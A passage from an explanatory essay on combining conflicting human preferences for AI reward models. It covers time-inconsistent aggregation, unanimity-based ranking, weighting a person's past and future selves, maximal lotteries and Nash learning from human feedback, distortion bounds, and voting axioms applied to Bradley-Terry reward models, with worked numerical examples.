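A patient rater always waits for 14 points, and an impatient one always takes 10 points sooner. The average of their judgements favours waiting when both rewards are at least a year away. Once that year has passed, it favours taking the 10 points immediately, even though neither rater has learned anything or changed their values.

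Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this problem is general. If people discount the future at different rates, any method of combining their utilities that respects unanimous preferences and does not just follow one person's preferences must be time-inconsistent, meaning that its later choices sometimes contradict its earlier plans. Adding up everyone's utility always produces a bias towards the present. In their laboratory experiments, about three-quarters of the "social planners", who chose on behalf of others, showed this bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. In *Collective Time Preferences*, they point out that the result also applies to a single person who combines several "personalities".

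Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that a group can be consistent if it gives up time invariance, which means judging the same choice the same way whenever it comes up. In the example, the developer could keep using the weights from the first day. The combined judgement would then still favour waiting after a year, because the patient rater's values would count for 0.9 and the impatient rater's for 0.5. After ten years, the patient rater would have 99.7% of the weight. For outcomes a century away, a consistent plan would therefore follow the most patient perspective almost completely.

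### Ranking only where everyone agrees

A more cautious approach is to leave disagreements unresolved. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose ranking x above y only if people never choose y when x is available, under any relevant condition. These conditions, which they call ancillary conditions and others call frames, include when the choice is made and how the options are presented. The same rule can combine perspectives if each perspective is treated as a frame.

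The rule never ranks options in a circle if researchers know what people would choose from every finite set of options. It also never treats a choice as a mistake if someone made it under a condition that counts. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this second property ranks fewer options. In Arrow's terms, they give up the requirement that the ranking be complete.

In the three-perspective example, the rule cannot rank any of the three responses, because in every pair each response is favoured by at least one perspective. It could still reject a fourth response that all three perspectives rank last, such as advice to resign before the new employer has made a firm offer. The rule can rank more pairs when perspectives mostly agree. In the Hungarian health study, respondents gave conflicting answers about whether a state was better than death in 11% of pairs, so the rule could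 have given an answer in up to 89%.

The rule needs more than pairwise comparisons if raters' own choices are circular. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. If researchers look only at the pairs, each option seems worse than another. The choice from all three makes a the only acceptable option in the full set. Preference datasets that contain only pairs would not show which option is acceptable in such cases.

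A developer can make the rule give an answer in more cases by excluding some frames. For example, a person might choose one option a day in advance and another when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it is less impulsive, and others the later one because the reward is easier to appreciate. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle which to trust, so a developer who excludes either frame is again choosing a perspective.

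The rule also accepts spurious unanimity, since both raters in the earlier example would choose the job over a guaranteed 0.5. Mongin would object that they would do so for conflicting reasons. Bernheim and Rangel base their rule on the choices themselves because they doubt that anyone can reliably recover the objectives behind them.

### Weighting a person's past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves. She keeps her current beliefs, which should already reflect what she knows about her other selves' beliefs, and takes a weighted average of the selves' values.

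His main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. Conservation suits her present values better. Police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose conservation scores 70 by her values now and later, while police work scores 40 by her present values and 75 by the values it would give her. If w is the weight on her present self, police work scores

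40 × w + 75 × (1 − w)

This is more than 70 only if w is less than one-seventh, or about 14%. At equal weights, police work scores 57.5, so she should choose conservation. Training an AI system only on hindsight ratings amounts to setting w to 0, which would favour police work. Relying only on approval by the user's present values sets w to 1.

The answer therefore depends on the weights, which somebody has to set. Pettigrew devotes the second part of his book to them, including how much past values should count and whether distant selves should count less than near ones. If Aneri sets the weights on the day she decides, her present self still determines the answer. A developer who sets them instead is deciding how much users should defer to their future selves.

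Considering only the preferences of future selves does not always help. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel would raise her literary standards until the novel no longer met them. She will regret her choice whether or not she writes it.

A weighted average also requires scores on a common scale. Arrow used rankings because he thought nobody could compare the strength of different people's preferences. Pettigrew argues that such comparisons are possible between the selves of one person, but a developer would still not know how to compare the daughter's year with her father's.

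### Keeping the scores separate

A developer could avoid weighting the perspectives by training the reward model to return a separate score for each. In the three-perspective example, A would score highest for the user's career, B for her daily life and C for her father. This would preserve each perspective's judgement, and someone who disagreed with the developer's priorities could see exactly where they differed.

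The drawback is that there is no single ranking, and training a chatbot requires a single score to optimize, so the developer has to combine the scores or choose between them. Alternatively, the developer can train the chatbot to set out all three considerations and let the user decide. This suits a decision that is mainly hers, but it gives her father no say unless she chooses to consider him.

### Choosing at random

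The last remedy is to choose a response at random, with a set probability for each. A method called maximal lotteries derives these probabilities from a hypothetical game in which two players each pick a response. A player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer her response minus the share who prefer her opponent's. The method gives each response the probability with which a player would pick it to avoid losing on average, whatever her opponent did.

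With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. The solution is to choose A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. An opponent who always picked A would break even on average, gaining 0.2 × 30 = 6 points against B and losing 0.3 × 20 = 6 against C. An opponent who always picked B or C would also break even. B is the least likely choice, even though it wins the Borda count.

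Two users with the same problem could therefore get opposite advice. A response can also become more likely to be chosen when some raters rank it lower. If 5% of the raters switch from perspective 2 to perspective 1, they move C from second place to last, yet the chance of choosing C rises from 30% to 40%. This happens because A now beats B by more, which makes C more useful as the response that beats A.

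Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to chatbots. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared it with ordinary RLHF by a measure called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

A distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. The researchers looked for the worst case for each method, assuming that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that her choices follow her own Bradley-Terry model. In this model, β measures how closely choices follow utilities. They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least

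(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum worst-case distortion | Share of the best average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | Above 99.99% | 5.00 | 20% |

The problem gets worse when users are more decisive, because a slight preference looks the same as a strong one if users almost always choose what they prefer.

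Nash learning achieves this lower limit, while RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice as high for large β. When the developer adds the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's distortion can increase exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the developer's method of selecting pairs makes certain responses appear together more often. Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these cases.

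These worst cases don't show how often RLHF does badly in practice. They also take average utility as the goal, so someone who wants to protect whoever is worst off would need a different measure.

### When a reward model breaks a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests RLHF against two conditions from voting theory. The first, Pareto optimality, here requires the method to rank one response above another if everyone prefers it. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if a majority supports a ranking's order for every pair of responses, the method must return that ranking. No such ranking exists in the three-perspective example, so the second condition requires nothing there.

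A Bradley-Terry model that can give each response any score meets the first condition but not the second. If 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, majorities support the ranking A, B, C, but B has a higher Borda score than A, by 1.4 to 1.2.

Reward models also have to score responses that no rater has seen, so they work from features of the text. Ge and colleagues studied models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. They proved that fitting such a model with the Bradley-Terry formula, or one of many similar formulas, can violate both conditions, even if every rater judges by a weighted sum of the same features.

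A simplified example shows how a reward model can reject something everyone wants. Suppose responses differ in practical detail and in reassurance:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of raters | 2 | 1 |
| 40% of raters | −1 | −2 |
| Fitted reward model | 0.04 | 0.41 |

All raters would trade one unit of reassurance for one more unit of detail, because this raises the score by 1 in both groups. But suppose that half the training pairs differ by 10 units of detail and the rest by 1 unit of reassurance, and that in both kinds of pair 60% of raters choose the response with more. The Bradley-Terry formula converts 60% into a score gap of 0.41 in each case. The model therefore assigns 0.041 to each unit of detail and 0.41 to each unit of reassurance, so it scores a unit of reassurance higher than a unit of detail, although every rater would choose the detail.

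Training on pairs that trade detail against reassurance would help, but it would not be enough if they made up only 1% of the pairs. Developers normally train the whole language model, including its features, so their reward models are more flexible than the ones in the proof. The theorem does not show how often large reward models make this mistake.

Ge and colleagues designed another method that meets both conditions. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, and it favours responses that beat many others by a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a more practical algorithm that also handles incomplete rankings and cycles. The algorithm broke the two conditions less often than the Bradley-Terry version on artificial and real preference data. The researchers were still looking for an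 efficient way to run it on large numbers of responses.

Adding a near-copy of one response can also change which response wins. With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, A beats B on the Borda count. If the developer adds a second response that turns the job down, so similar to C that raters split evenly between the two, B wins instead, because it beats an average of 1.80 of the other responses and A beats 1.60. This could easily happen when a chatbot generates the responses, since it may word the same advice in several ways. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites work from 2025 showing that developers can prevent such effects by reweighting the Bradley-Terry comparisons. They would need a way to identify near-copies.

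### When combining works

The cycle in the example depends on the father ranking the remote trial last. The three responses have a natural order, with the trial between taking the job and turning it down. If the father preferred the trial to a permanent move, his ranking would be C, B, A. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, B would then beat A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%. Majorities never form a cycle when the options lie along a line and everyone, on each side of their favourite, prefers the options closer to it. A developer could check whether raters' rankings fit this pattern before combining them. If every perspective gives the same ranking, a majority vote and the Borda count both produce that ranking.

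Combining also works better when the developer knows how many labels came from each perspective and how much each perspective should count. Suppose 20% of the labels come from raters who imagine being the user, and the developer wants that perspective to have half the weight. Counting each of those labels 2.5 times and each of the others 0.625 times achieves this. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second favour the job, the weighted share in favour is 60%, compared with 42% unweighted. The developer must have recorded each label's perspective, and still has to justify the equal weights.

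Random mistakes are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose raters in the three-perspective example click on the wrong response in 20% of comparisons, regardless of the pair. The 65% majority for A over B shrinks to 59%, and the Borda scores of A and B move from 1.05 and 1.10 to 1.03 and 1.06. The order stays the same, and enough extra labels will reveal it. If mistakes are more common in close comparisons, they can change a mixed group's ranking, so averaging the raters within each perspective first is safer. Ge and colleagues similarly think that the usual way of fitting a reward model suits raters who estimate the same thing with some error, but not raters with different values.
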